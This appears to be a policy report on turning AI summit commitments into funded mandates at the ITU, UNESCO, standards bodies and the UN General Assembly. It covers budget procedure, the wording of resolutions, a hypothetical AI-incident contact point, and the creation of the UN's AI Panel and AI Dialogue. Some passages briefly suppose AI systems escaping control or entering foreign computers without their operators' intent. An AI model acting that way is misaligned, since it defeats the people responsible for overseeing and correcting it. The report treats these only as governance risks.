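According to Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026), the ITU Council's members for 2027 to 2030 include Britain, South Korea, France, India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. These are all the countries that have hosted an AI summit since Bletchley or are due to host one by 2028. They could therefore propose a follow-up to their own declarations without an outside sponsor, although they would still need to convince their telecommunications ministries. The United States and China also have seats, but Russia does not.

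The Council met from 28 April to 8 May in 2026. If it meets in spring again in 2027, it will do so before the Geneva summit, and the first session after the summit will be in 2028. The Swiss could avoid this delay by asking the 2027 session for a study on a subject they expect the summit to raise.

The larger obstacle is money. ITU's members choose how much to contribute, within set classes, and the value of each unit of contribution has not risen for years. At the Council's 2026 session, the secretariat said it would not propose an increase at the Doha conference, and that any adjustment under a new method would take effect only from 2032. Many councillors wanted ITU to find savings before it took on new work, according to ITU's *Report by the Chair of the Standing Committee on Administration and Management* (2026). ITU's convention requires conferences to consider the financial effects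 of their decisions, but some councillors thought advance estimates unreliable because proposals change so much during negotiations. Others thought at least a rough figure should be possible.

ITU has so far funded its AI work partly from surplus funds. It closed 2025 with a surplus of CHF 11.44 million, and in May 2026 its Council gave CHF 1.0 million of that to AI for Good, according to ITU's *Allocations of savings achieved in 2025 budget implementation* (2026). The money is for 18 consultants and short-term project staff in 2026 and 2027, or about CHF 56,000 each. They would help with publicity, finding sponsors, cooperation with other standards bodies and technical guidance for developing countries. In another paper with the same title, ITU put its planned regular budget for 2025 at CHF 164.3 million and described the surplus as a way to finance activities outside the regular budget.

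The Secretary-General explained in the same paper that the surplus came mostly from one-off effects, so the Council cannot count on another. The Council asked her to report to the Doha conference on how AI for Good could be sustained. Sponsors help, though some contributions are small. Innovate Australia, for example, gave CHF 20,000 for the 2025 summit, according to ITU's list of contributions (2026).

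An AI safety task would also compete with work that ITU has a legal duty to do. Its radio staff must process applications for satellite networks within four months, but the wait had reached about fourteen months. In December 2025 they received filings for roughly 200,000 satellites. When the head of the radio bureau asks for engineers to meet a treaty deadline, a voluntary register of AI incidents will look easy to postpone. A summit host that wants the register should offer to pay for its first few years and ask the Council to fund at least one post from the regular budget.

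### UNESCO's recommendation and the American withdrawal

UNESCO has gone furthest in getting governments to agree on a common text on AI. In November 2019 its General Conference, the meeting of all its members, asked for a draft text on the ethics of AI. The sponsors of the request could connect the subject to all of UNESCO's fields. A group of 24 experts wrote the first version in 2020, and governments negotiated it in spring 2021. In November 2021, 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence.

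They could finish in two years partly because a recommendation does not bind them. The text calls for human oversight, assessments of AI's ethical impact and protection of personal data, and opposes using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. It was written before ChatGPT and has no procedure for testing the most capable models or responding if one escapes control, so a government could follow it in full without having anyone who could evaluate a frontier model.

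UNESCO's constitution nevertheless requires each member to submit a recommendation to its competent national authorities within a year of the end of the General Conference session that adopted it, and to report on the action it has taken. Reports on the AI recommendation are due every four years. A government faces no penalty for sending a thin report or none, but officials in its capital at least have to ask each other what has been done.

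The more useful follow-up has been a questionnaire that UNESCO calls the Readiness Assessment Methodology. A government works through it with UNESCO's help to find gaps in its laws, institutions and skills, and dozens of countries have begun or completed it. Donors such as Japan and the European Commission have supported the work. The process is a real help to a ministry with two people assigned to AI. The questionnaire could also include AI safety questions, such as who in the country would receive a warning about a dangerous model.

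The United States was not a member of UNESCO when the recommendation was adopted. It had left at the end of 2018, and it became subject to the reporting duty when it rejoined in July 2023. Two years later the Trump administration announced that the country would leave again, effective 31 December 2026. UNESCO said at the time that the American contribution was about 8 per cent of its total budget, a serious loss but much smaller than the share it lost when the United States stopped paying in 2011.

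The withdrawal does not end the recommendation or change the other members' duties. But from January 2027 the United States, which has most of the leading AI developers, will have no duty to report and no vote on revisions. American companies can still cooperate voluntarily, as Microsoft, Salesforce and Mastercard did when they agreed in 2024 to apply the recommendation's principles. A sponsor whose task depends on information from American laboratories should take that task elsewhere. The American absence matters less if the task is to help governments with little expertise of their own.

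UNESCO's General Conference next meets in the autumn of 2027, a few months after the Geneva summit. Of the governing bodies discussed here, it is best timed to take up a request from the summit quickly, provided that a member has alerted the Executive Board, which prepares the agenda, before the summit begins.

### International standards bodies

ISO shares a committee on AI with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which also works through national institutes. A sponsor has to persuade one of these institutes, or another body entitled to do so, to propose a new standard to the committee. The project needs a majority in a ballot and usually about five countries willing to send experts. The experts' employers pay for their time, so large companies are well represented. Writing a standard commonly takes about three years. In December 2023 the committee published ISO/IEC 42001,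 on how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Auditors can certify a company against this standard, which they cannot do with a summit declaration, but it sets no limit on how dangerous a frontier model may be. ISO, IEC and ITU also maintain a database of more than 800 AI standards and technical publications with the engineering association IEEE, and they adopted a joint statement on developing AI standards at a summit in December 2025.

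### Comparing the routes

| Organisation | Time taken | Money | Members | Next opening after June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | About 15 months from the G7's promise to launch | Core budget, plus grants for extra projects | 38 at the launch; not China or India | Committees meet all year |
| ITU | New policy every four years; Council decisions yearly | Flat contributions; AI relies partly on surpluses and sponsors | 194, including the US and China | Probably the Council in 2028 |
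| UNESCO | Two years from request to recommendation | Regular budget, plus donors for follow-up | 194, including the US until the end of 2026 | General Conference in autumn 2027 |
| ISO and IEC | About three years for a standard | Experts' employers and national institutes | National standards bodies, including those of the US and China | Any time |

The OECD moved quickly in large part because the G7 asked for something modest. The G7 wanted companies to fill in a questionnaire, and the OECD, which has run surveys for decades, could do that with its existing staff. If the G7 had asked it to inspect laboratories, fifteen months would hardly have been enough to agree on who should control access to them.

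A sponsor can often tell that a request is failing in time to rescue it. One sign is that a governing body "welcomes" or "notes" the task without budgeting for it. When ITU's Secretary-General submitted her 2026 report on AI, the Council was formally asked only to note it. The funding decision, which determined how many people worked on AI, came in a separate paper, so a sponsor who followed only the AI item would have missed it.

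Delegates may also narrow the task until it matches the agency's existing work, even when the sponsors care about safety. A draft resolution from the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity, a regional group of governments, proposed standards work on "Artificial Intelligence safety and trustworthiness in telecommunications/ICTs", according to APT's *New Res (AI)*. A Chinese delegate led on it, with help from India, Malaysia and Iran. Limiting the work to telecommunications/ICTs makes the proposal easier to adopt, but leaves out most of what the governments at Seoul meant by AI safety. Some narrowing is sensible because it keeps the agency within its powers, but the remaining task should still help with the problem the summit raised.

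A third warning sign is that the agency presents a list of everything it already does on AI as its response. This is harder to spot because it looks like success. ITU's yearly catalogue of AI projects across the UN system grew from 406 entries in 2024 to 729 in 2025. Some of that growth is surely new work, and some may be better record-keeping. To tell the difference, a sponsor can ask the secretariat which projects began because of the resolution and which posts would disappear if the members repealed it.

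## Writing the mandate and paying for it

A few verbs in a resolution often determine whether an organisation responds with new work or with a list of existing projects. Most UN resolutions have two parts, as the UN's editorial manual explains. Members give their reasons in the preamble. In the operative paragraphs, the only part that can assign tasks, they state an opinion or the action to take.

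### What the verbs oblige

| Verb in a General Assembly resolution | Addressed to the Secretary-General | Addressed to governments or specialised agencies |
|---|---|---|
| "Decides" | Creates or changes something at once, such as a meeting or a post | Binds governments only on the UN's own affairs, such as the budget |
| "Requests" | An instruction | A recommendation |
| "Calls upon", "invites", "encourages" | A suggestion | A suggestion |
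| "Welcomes", "notes", "takes note of" | No task | No task |

UN budget officials also look at the verbs to judge whether a paragraph will cost money. According to the UN's *Overview of Programme Budget Implications process for the Main Committees* (2022), they normally find a cost only if the paragraph contains a binding request or decision and the activity is new or larger than before. "Requests a new report" meets both conditions. "Invites a new report" fails the first because the Secretary-General may decline, and "decides to maintain" fails the second because the work already exists. A sponsor who softens "requests" to "invites" to win over a reluctant delegation may therefore lose the funding.

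A request to "the United Nations system" probably won't produce a cost estimate, even with a strong verb, because the same slides group the UN system as a whole with outside parties such as civil society.

A strong verb can also achieve little if the task is vague. Williams (2022), a UN budget official, gives the example of a request to "continue to strengthen internal controls" in *Drafting of General Assembly Resolutions on Budgetary Matters*, and explains that the Secretariat carries out such requests as far as it can with the staff it has. Delegates sometimes choose such wording because it gets a text adopted by consensus without adding to the budget.

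Some phrases in budget resolutions have technical meanings that outsiders may not guess. To "take note of" a report by the Secretary-General is neutral, but to take note of a single paragraph in a report by ACABQ, the expert committee that advises on the budget, is to reject the advice in that paragraph. Under the conventions described in the UN's *Frequently asked questions about the Fifth Committee and its working practices*, if ACABQ has recommended cutting two AI posts, delegates who "take note of" that paragraph keep both posts, while delegates who "recall" it accept the cut. A decision to "reduce" a budget line starts from the Secretary-General's figure, and one to "further reduce" it starts from ACABQ's lower figure. A sponsor needs a colleague on the budget committee who knows these conventions.

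### What resolution 80/251 adds

In resolution 80/251 members also agreed principles for writing new mandates. These are the paragraphs of the UN General Assembly's *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (2026) that matter most to someone drafting a new one:

| Paragraph | Subject | Verb | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Sponsors supply a short concept note | "Agrees" that they "shall" | Members' commitment, with no penalty |
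| 3 | The Secretariat helps sponsors who ask | "Requests" | Instruction to the Secretary-General |
| 4 | A complete and current registry of mandates | "Requests" | Instruction to the Secretary-General |
| 5 | Clear scope, activities and timelines; an end date "as appropriate" | "Commits to" | Members' commitment |
| 7 | Only the meetings and reports that the goal requires | "Commits to" | Members' commitment |
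| 9 | Money for tasks that existing budgets cannot absorb | "Agrees" that members "shall" | Members' commitment, subject to the usual budget procedure |
| 10 | Absorbing costs where appropriate | "Encourages" | Suggestion to the Secretary-General |
| 13 | A review clause in every new or renewed mandate | "Agrees to include" | Members' commitment |
| 13 | A review every three to five years | "Encourages" | Suggestion to members |
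| 15 | Money for the reviews | "Encourages" | Suggestion to members |

Only the instructions to the Secretary-General bind anyone in the ordinary sense. Members have committed themselves to the rest, but the same majority can depart from it in its next resolution. A mandate without a concept note or review clause would still be valid. Sponsors provide the note for members' information, "without prejudice to negotiations" on the merits. An opponent's complaint that the note is missing may be embarrassing, but it cannot stop a vote.

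The rules are less strict than press accounts suggest. JURIST's *UN General Assembly passes resolution overhauling mandate system across UN bodies* (2026) reported that new mandates must include a summary, specific criteria and implementation benchmarks. The closest thing to a summary is the concept note, which accompanies a draft but is not part of it. Paragraph 13 mentions criteria and indicators only as things a review clause "could include".

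The concept note is still worth writing. It covers the reasons for the mandate, its objectives and expected impact, existing mandates on the subject, the proposed activities, a rough cost, a timetable, a contact in the Secretariat and a lead organisation. A sponsor who cannot name a lead organisation has a serious problem, and writing the note helps them find it before negotiations begin.

The survey of existing mandates is a check for duplication. Sponsors of an AI mandate will have to explain why the AI Panel and the AI Dialogue, the bodies created by resolution 79/325, do not already cover the task. Searching the registry is a good start but may not be enough, because members asked the Secretary-General to link it to other registries in the UN system only "as appropriate". A sponsor should also search the resolutions of ITU and UNESCO.

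Members can ask the Secretariat for help with the lead organisation and the cost. They also asked it to publish drafting guidance and a catalogue of typical costs. Such help increases the Secretariat's influence over mandates, an influence that Russia and others objected to. IISD (2026) noted that a working group of member states had until the end of May 2026 to prepare templates and model clauses for reviewing or ending a mandate.

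The review clause matters most for a new institution. Members ordered a review of the Assembly's existing mandates but exempted those that create institutions, unless members agree otherwise. If sponsors set up a new AI body without a review clause, it may never be scheduled for review. End dates are even rarer than review clauses. Limon observed in *It is time for States and other actors* that the UN Human Rights Council has never put an end date in its resolutions. Under paragraph 20, a mandate without an end date remains valid until the UN has fully carried it out or members change or end it.

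### How a new task gets money

Rule 153 in the UN's *Rules of Procedure of the General Assembly* prevents delegates from spending money without first seeing the bill. A committee may not recommend a resolution that involves expenditure unless the Secretary-General has supplied an estimate. The Assembly may not vote on it until the Fifth Committee, its budget committee, has had a chance to state the effect on the budget. The estimate is called a statement of programme budget implications, usually shortened to PBI. The procedure runs as follows:

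1. The sponsors choose a committee and circulate a draft. AI has no single home in the Assembly. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *High-Level Week Is Over, Now the Real Work Begins* (2026) places its military side in the First Committee and its human rights side in the Third. At this stage budget officials may indicate whether they expect a cost and roughly how large it is.
2. The committee's staff send the final draft to the budget officials, who have at least 48 hours to consult the departments concerned.
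3. The Secretary-General's staff issue the estimate. If the money is for a future year whose budget proposal they have not yet published, they read out an oral statement and include the cost in that proposal. If they have already published it, or the money is for the current year, they must issue a formal PBI.
4. The committee adopts the draft resolution.
5. ACABQ examines the PBI and recommends approving, cutting or rejecting the money.
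6. The Fifth Committee negotiates, starting from ACABQ's figures.
7. The full Assembly adopts the resolution and the money, in separate texts.

Drafts with a PBI must reach the Fifth Committee by 1 December. The Geneva summit is in June 2027, so a draft's sponsors would have about five months to turn a promise made there into a final text and get it through another committee. They would almost certainly need a formal PBI to get money for 2028. The UN's *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025) came out in May 2025 and left out the cost of decisions that members might take later that year. If the 2028 proposal follows the same timetable, it will appear shortly before the summit.

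Even a small change costs money. In 2024 a committee wanted to add one paragraph to the plan for the UN's economic and social work, at an estimated cost of $358,500, according to the UN General Assembly's *Programme budget implications relating to the programme budget for 2025*. The Fifth Committee first took up this estimate on 16 October and settled it on 24 December, UN General Assembly records show. For a disarmament decision in the 2021 budget, officials estimated $286,900: $198,400 for the disarmament section, $85,000 for conference services and $3,500 for administration in Geneva. They charged it to the contingency fund, a UN General Assembly document shows. The fund covers decisions that members take after the budget proposal is ready.

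An AI request reaches delegates when they are busiest. At the Assembly's 80th session, the first compiled draft of the main budget resolution had 823 paragraphs, many of them competing versions of the same text. ACABQ's figures will probably stand, as they did for ODET, so sponsors should prepare for its questions at least as carefully as for the debate in their own committee.

### "Within existing resources"

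This phrase often settles a negotiation because each side can read it differently. The sponsor gets a task, and the governments that pay most avoid a larger bill. But budget officials warn in their slides that the phrase does not rule out extra costs. ACABQ was concerned about a near-identical phrase, "within available resources", a quarter-century ago. It stressed that the Secretariat must tell delegates accurately whether there is enough money for a new activity, and the Assembly endorsed this in resolution 54/249.

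A sponsor who has to accept the phrase can use that rule. The sponsor's delegate should ask the Secretariat, in a formal meeting, which staff will do the work and what they will stop doing. If the Secretariat answers that nobody is free, the record will show that members knew this when they voted.

Resolution 80/251 left the argument unsettled. In one paragraph members agreed to pay for tasks that the UN cannot absorb, and in the next they encouraged the Secretary-General to absorb costs where appropriate. The dispute in each case will be over which costs the UN can absorb. It can probably absorb the cost of a yearly paragraph on AI incidents in an existing report, but not the cost of staffing a phone line at night.

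Another option comes from the Secretary-General's review of mandates, which suggested that members avoid new tasks unless they provide money or explicitly drop other work, according to IISD's *UN80 Initiative launches report reviewing implementation of mandates*. A sponsor of an AI mandate could, for instance, offer to merge two old technology reports. The saving might be small, but few sponsors offer any, and it would answer the complaint that new mandates only ever add work.

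### Voluntary contributions

Members may instead leave the cost to donors. On 25 June 2026 the Assembly voted 153 to 1 to proclaim 2027 to 2036 the International Decade of Strengthening of Peace for Future Generations. Xinhua's *UNGA proclaims 2027-2036 as Int'l Decade of Strengthening of Peace* (2026) reported that voluntary contributions should cover the costs of all resulting activities. Members also invited governments, UN organisations and civil society to help observe the decade. The text must have been easier to support because it requires nobody to pay and nobody outside the Secretariat to act.

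That is a reasonable way to fund a commemoration, because a year with fewer conferences does little harm. It is much riskier for a service that others rely on. Donations have fallen short for two courts that depend on them, one that tried Khmer Rouge leaders in Cambodia and one that handles the remaining work from the Sierra Leone war crimes cases. For 2026, the Assembly allowed the Secretary-General to commit up to $1,856,700 for the Cambodian court and $2,771,700 for the Sierra Leone court, according to the UN General Assembly's *Special subjects relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025). Members called the Sierra Leone money a "bridging financing mechanism", but they have been deciding on similar requests for the Cambodian court since 2014.

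The courts had archives to keep and, in Sierra Leone's case, witnesses to protect, so members could hardly let them close. An AI office that ran out of donors would have a weaker case for being rescued. If only voluntary money is available, the sponsor should get a signed multi-year pledge before the vote and specify in the text what happens when the pledge ends.

### The UN's finances in 2026

The UN's regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, about 7 per cent less than in 2025 but roughly $200 million more than Guterres had proposed under his UN80 reforms, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly approves $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026* (2025). IISD reported that the UN's controller told delegates the budget would abolish 2,900 posts. By October 2026 Guterres put the reduction at 3,116 posts, according to allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says* (2026).

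The UN Secretary-General has proposed a budget of $3.3 billion for 2027, a further cut of $40.8 million, or 1.2 per cent (Global Issues, *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says*, 2026). These figures imply a 2026 baseline somewhat below $3.45 billion, so subtracting $3.3 billion from $3.45 billion would overstate the cut.

Approving a budget also doesn't guarantee that the cash will arrive. Members owed a record $1.57 billion to the regular budget at the end of 2025, according to the UN's *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts* (2026). The UN began 2026 with no cash reserves, and by the end of April the unpaid total had reached about $2.8 billion, Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026) reported. Some of that was dues that members pay later in the year. But on 1 July the controller said regular-budget cash would run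 out by the end of August unless more came in. He expected the United States, the largest debtor, to owe about $1.8 billion by the end of the year if it paid nothing more. In October India still called the level of unpaid dues "unacceptably high", according to The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026).

Members fixed one part of the problem. A 75-year-old rule required the UN to credit unspent funds to its members, even when the money was unspent because members had never paid it. On 30 June the Assembly suspended the rule for four years where credits are not backed by cash. Without the change, the UN would have returned $420 million from the regular budget in January 2027, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). The controller compared the result to a boat that can reach the coast for repairs.

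Even after a sponsor wins approval for new posts, hiring may be delayed. In 2025 the Secretariat set out to hold back around $600 million, about 17 per cent of the budget, to avoid defaulting on payments, and restricted hiring from the start of the year. Such restrictions especially affect new posts because they are still vacant. The politics are also unfavourable. The American delegate said that the United States expects further reforms in the 2027 and 2028 budgets, with no duplication, and a dozen UN bodies already work on AI. A small request for a task that no other office performs therefore has a better chance than an ambitious one, and a host government's pledge to cover the first year's costs would protect the launch from a hiring freeze.

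### A hypothetical mandate for notifying states of AI incidents

Suppose governments at the Geneva summit promise to tell one another about serious AI incidents, and a member state brings the promise to the General Assembly in autumn 2027. The two texts below, which no government has tabled, illustrate how the same promise could turn out.

| Element | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
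| What counts | "Significant AI-related incidents" | *Decides* that a serious AI incident is one in which an AI system acts in a way its operator did not intend and, as a result, at least ten people die, an essential public service stops for more than 24 hours, or the system enters computers in another state without permission |
| Addressee and task | *Encourages* the United Nations system to consider ways of sharing information | *Requests* the Secretary-General to run, through ODET, a contact point that receives notices of such incidents from member states and forwards them to all member states |
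| Governments | *Calls upon* all stakeholders to exchange information, as appropriate | *Invites* member states to name a national contact by 31 March 2028 and to send notice within 72 hours of learning of an incident |
| Deadline | "In a timely manner" | *Requests* the Secretary-General to open the contact point by 1 July 2028 and to forward each notice within 24 hours of receiving it |
| Money | Within existing resources | Four posts from 1 April 2028, in a separate budget text |
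| Report | *Requests* the Secretary-General to keep the Assembly informed | *Requests* a report in autumn 2029 on the number of notices, the time taken to forward them and what recipients did in response |
| Review | None | *Decides* to review the mandate in autumn 2030 on the basis of that report and a survey of national contacts |
| End | None | *Decides* that the mandate will end on 31 December 2031 unless the Assembly renews it |

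The strong version still only "invites" governments to send notices, because the Assembly cannot oblige them to. Fighting for a stronger verb would use up goodwill without creating an enforceable duty. The sponsors should save their effort for the paragraphs addressed to the Secretary-General.

The definition would be the hardest part to negotiate. The threshold of ten deaths excludes most road accidents involving driverless cars, which national regulators can handle. The word "intend" excludes cases where criminals deliberately use a model to attack a hospital. Some governments would want those cases included, with good reason, but then most notices might concern ordinary cybercrime, and the few about runaway systems could be overlooked. The third test has no threshold for damage, because a system that has entered computers abroad is worth knowing about before it does harm.

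The strong version could fail too. A government might keep quiet about an incident to protect its own developers, and the UN can do little about that. A government might also never hear about an incident because the company involved did not report it, though national reporting laws would help. The 2029 report would show whether notices were arriving. If they were not, the office would close on its end date unless members voted to keep it.

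The weak version could pass by consensus, with the support of the United States and China, and a notification system without them would miss many of the incidents that matter. ODET could also use it to start something small. These are good reasons to accept the weak version if the sponsors have already fixed a date for a second, stronger text. If they haven't, it will stand indefinitely and delegates will cite it as proof that the UN is already dealing with the matter.

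UN officials cost each post at a standard rate for its grade and location, which covers more than the salary. Two public figures give a rough idea of the likely cost. UNTalent's *Programme Budget Officer*, a job-site advertisement, estimates pay of $159,743 to $205,956 for a P-4 (a mid-level professional with about seven years' experience) in New York. The lower figure is a base salary of $90,970 plus 75.6 per cent for the location. ODET's approved budget for 2025 works out at about $257,000 for each of its six posts.

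| Basis for four P-4 posts | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only, lowest | 4 × $159,743 | $638,972 |
| Pay only, highest | 4 × $205,956 | $823,824 |
| ODET's 2025 average | 4 × $257,167 | About $1,029,000 |

The sponsors should plan for about $1 million a year. The pay figures leave out pensions, health insurance and allowances, and ODET's average may be somewhat high for a P-4 because it includes the head of the office, so the sponsors should request the official standard rates from the Secretariat for their concept note. If the staff start in April 2028, the mandate would cost about $770,000 that year and about $3.9 million in total by the end of 2031. Secure software and the translation of notices would be extra.

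Four people are enough for an on-call rota, each on duty one week in four. If members wanted somebody at a desk day and night, the team would need at least five people and probably six, because four people on 40-hour weeks cover only 160 of the week's 168 hours, even before holidays. Splitting the team between New York and Nairobi would cover more of the day during normal working hours. It would also suit the Secretary-General's plan to move posts to cheaper locations, since Nairobi is to receive the most relocated posts in 2027.

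The annual cost is about 0.03 per cent of the 2026 regular budget, so no government could seriously call it unaffordable. Opponents would more likely say that ODET should manage with the staff it has. The sponsors can reply that ODET cannot promise to forward every notice within 24 hours unless somebody is always available to do it.

The posts need their own paragraph in the Fifth Committee's text, because the Assembly takes budget decisions only on that committee's recommendation. The paragraph could read: "*Decides* to establish four P-4 posts in the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies with effect from 1 April 2028". If the PBI mentions the four posts but the Fifth Committee's text omits this paragraph, the contact point will have no staff to meet its deadline.

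### Faults that show in the text

A reader can find most of the common faults in a draft mandate without knowing anything about the politics behind it:

- The task appears only in the preamble.
- The addressee is "the United Nations system" or "all stakeholders", or several offices share the task and none has the lead.
- The Secretary-General is only "encouraged" or "invited" to do something that the sponsors regard as essential.
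- "Requests" comes before "continue", "strengthen" or "enhance", with no new product that anyone could ask to see.
- The main term has no definition, so each government can decide for itself whether an event qualifies.
- "Timely" or "as appropriate" stands where a date should be.
- The draft adds a new activity "within existing resources" but names no work that will stop.
- Donors are to pay, and nothing in the draft covers the year in which they don't.
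- A specialised agency has a task, but no paragraph invites its governing body to take it up.
- The start date falls before the staff could be in place.
- The required report covers "the implementation of the present resolution", which a list of meetings would satisfy.
- There is no review date, or it comes so early that the office will have no results to show.

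## A worked case: from the Global Digital Compact to the UN's AI Panel and AI Dialogue

In resolution 79/325, which created the AI Panel and the AI Dialogue, the General Assembly made several of the mistakes just listed. Members provided no new money, named no lead office and left themselves free to skip the review. Both bodies still started work within eleven months. Members have mostly received the things they attached a name and a date to, and have had trouble with the rest.

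### From the Compact to a resolution

Most of what governments wrote about AI in the UN's *Global Digital Compact*, adopted on 22 September 2024, assigns no one a task. They recognised the need for a risk-based approach and said they would promote scientific understanding and human oversight. They were more specific in paragraph 56 (as numbered in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*), where they committed to establish a scientific panel on AI "within the United Nations" and to start a global dialogue on AI governance, held alongside existing UN meetings.

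They then asked the President of the General Assembly to appoint two co-facilitators, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, during the session that had just begun. The co-facilitators would work out the details with governments. This was ordinary procedure, but it immediately made someone responsible for the promise, which never happened with the Seoul promise on thresholds.

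Talks opened on 17 January 2025. According to the calendar in the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue*, outside organisations had three weeks in February to send in their views, and delegates received a full draft on 19 March. They had gone through it five times by 12 May, and four revisions followed.

Delegates kept rewriting the paragraph on what governments should agree about AI by the time they review the Compact in 2027. Under the 4 June draft, the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), governments would only have included a chapter on AI in that review. Under the UN's 24 June draft, they would have prepared a separate resolution on AI governance. The UN's 17 July draft replaced the resolution with a negotiated declaration that companies and other organisations could endorse.

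The final text uses none of these versions. Instead, the co-chairs of the second AI Dialogue will hold "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings" about priorities. Consultations can end without a text, and "common understandings" has no settled legal meaning. The July version would have let companies sign up to a UN document, which might have helped bring the Seoul commitments into the UN.

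Other paragraphs became stricter. On 4 June, delegates only encouraged candidates for the AI Panel to disclose conflicts of interest; by 24 June they required it. That month they also added a limit of two experts per nationality. In July they replaced it with a limit of two per employer or other affiliation, but in the end they kept both limits. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* noted that the draft of 4 June contained less detail about both bodies than earlier drafts.

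UN General Assembly records show that the Assembly's President submitted the final draft, so it did not belong to any one government or bloc. Members adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025. In the UN account of the meeting, the European Union's speaker stressed the AI Panel's scientific independence. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, wanted a real part in the process and help building AI capacity. It warned other delegations not to mistake the group's flexibility for a retreat from those priorities.

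### What members assigned, and what they left out

These are the main tasks in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025):

| Paragraph | Who is to act | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI Panel | One "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, with thematic briefs if it sees a need; up to two updates a year to the Assembly |
| 3 | Secretary-General ("requests") | Hold an open call and recommend 40 names for the Assembly to appoint |
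| 5 and 6 | AI Dialogue ("decides") | Meet for up to two days a year, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027 |
| 7 | President of the Assembly ("invites") | Appoint two co-chairs for each AI Dialogue, who choose the main topics and draft a summary |
| 8 | Co-chairs of the second AI Dialogue ("decides") | Hold the consultations on "common understandings" |
| 10 | Secretary-General ("requests") | Facilitate "appropriate Secretariat support", "within existing resources and mandates" |
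| 11 | Governments, companies and foundations ("encourages") | Give voluntary contributions, which must be made public |
| 12 | General Assembly ("may") | Decide at the Compact's review whether the two bodies' terms of reference continue |

Paragraph 10 is the weakest. The Secretary-General only has to "facilitate" support, and he may draw it from anywhere in the UN system, including an inter-agency working group on AI. Members did not mention any staff posts, or ODET, which they had created eight months earlier. The 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, and most presumably have other jobs. They need people to search the literature, manage drafts and check references, but the paragraph leaves this to UN staff who already have other work.

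The resolution contains no binding rules. Governments need not respond to the AI Panel's findings, and members only encouraged UN agencies to consider them when helping countries build AI capacity. The resolution does not cover thresholds for dangerous models, incident reports or the promises companies made at Seoul. The first of the AI Dialogue's seven topics is safe, secure and trustworthy AI, but members set up the Dialogue mainly to help meet the UN's development goals and narrow digital divides.

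The AI Panel can still write about loss of control, since its assessments are to cover risks as well as opportunities. But its job is to synthesise and analyse existing research, and it has no right to ask developers for the results of model tests they haven't published.

Neither body may deal with military AI. On 4 June, delegates only recalled that the Compact covered the non-military domain. By 17 July they had limited the two bodies' own activities to that domain, so the experts cannot take up military uses by reading their task broadly. The exclusion probably made agreement easier. The Assembly deals with military AI in separate resolutions, which the United States and Russia have opposed, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States voted against one on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. In November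 2026 governments put off discussing the regulation of AI-based weapons at the UN until 2028, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

### The 40 experts and the American objection

More than 2,600 people applied for the 40 places on the AI Panel. ITU, ODET and UNESCO reviewed the applications, and Guterres sent the Assembly his list. In February 2026 members approved it by 117 votes to 2, the AP reported. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The experts include two Americans, two Chinese and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

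The United States had asked for the recorded vote, according to the UN. Its delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the AI Panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence" and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. She added that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the selection had not been transparent.

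The charge of overreach is legally weak. The General Assembly established the AI Panel, not Guterres, as the AP wrote, and the UN Charter lets the Assembly commission studies on economic and social cooperation and create bodies to carry them out. The panel's experts summarise research and may not prescribe policy. Washington also let the resolution through in August 2025, six months before it objected in February. At the same August meeting, the American delegate called for a vote on a text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries, and cast the only vote against it. She could have done the same for the AI resolution, which nobody challenged. A government does not lose its legal objections by staying quiet once, but its silence makes it harder to argue later that the Assembly had no power to create the panel.

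Perhaps Lovelace meant "competence" in the everyday sense, that the UN does not know enough about AI. Members had partly anticipated this concern by requiring outstanding expertise for the AI Panel and barring UN employees from it.

The complaint about transparency is stronger. The resolution requires a public call with published criteria, but it does not require the Secretary-General to explain why he preferred one candidate to another. He recommended exactly 40 people for the 40 seats, and members voted on them together. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that Ukraine supported the creation of the AI Panel but objected to the Russian expert, Andrei Neznamov, over what its delegate described as close links with Russian state institutions. Ukraine abstained on the whole list. Candidates have to disclose conflicts of interest, but members did not say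 that the public may see the disclosures.

Lovelace's worry about influence concerns the future, so nobody can refute it yet. An expert summary can become the accepted starting point for negotiations, and non-binding "common understandings" may later be written into a treaty or national laws. Supporters of the AI Panel hope for much the same influence. That prospect would be a reason for the United States to take part and argue its case, but the administration has drawn the opposite conclusion. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that at a Security Council meeting in September 2026 the US representative again rejected global governance of AI, while China called for limits and close cooperation.

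American opposition cannot close the AI Panel, but it may lower the quality of the Panel's work, because American developers have less reason to brief a UN panel if their own government thinks it should not exist.

### The first report and the Geneva meeting

The AI Panel released a preliminary report in July 2026, about five months after the vote, and has since started publishing thematic briefs. Once its experts were in place, the Panel was about as quick as the interim International AI Safety Report, which took about six months from the Bletchley summit. But a preliminary report is a smaller achievement than the full annual report that member states ordered.

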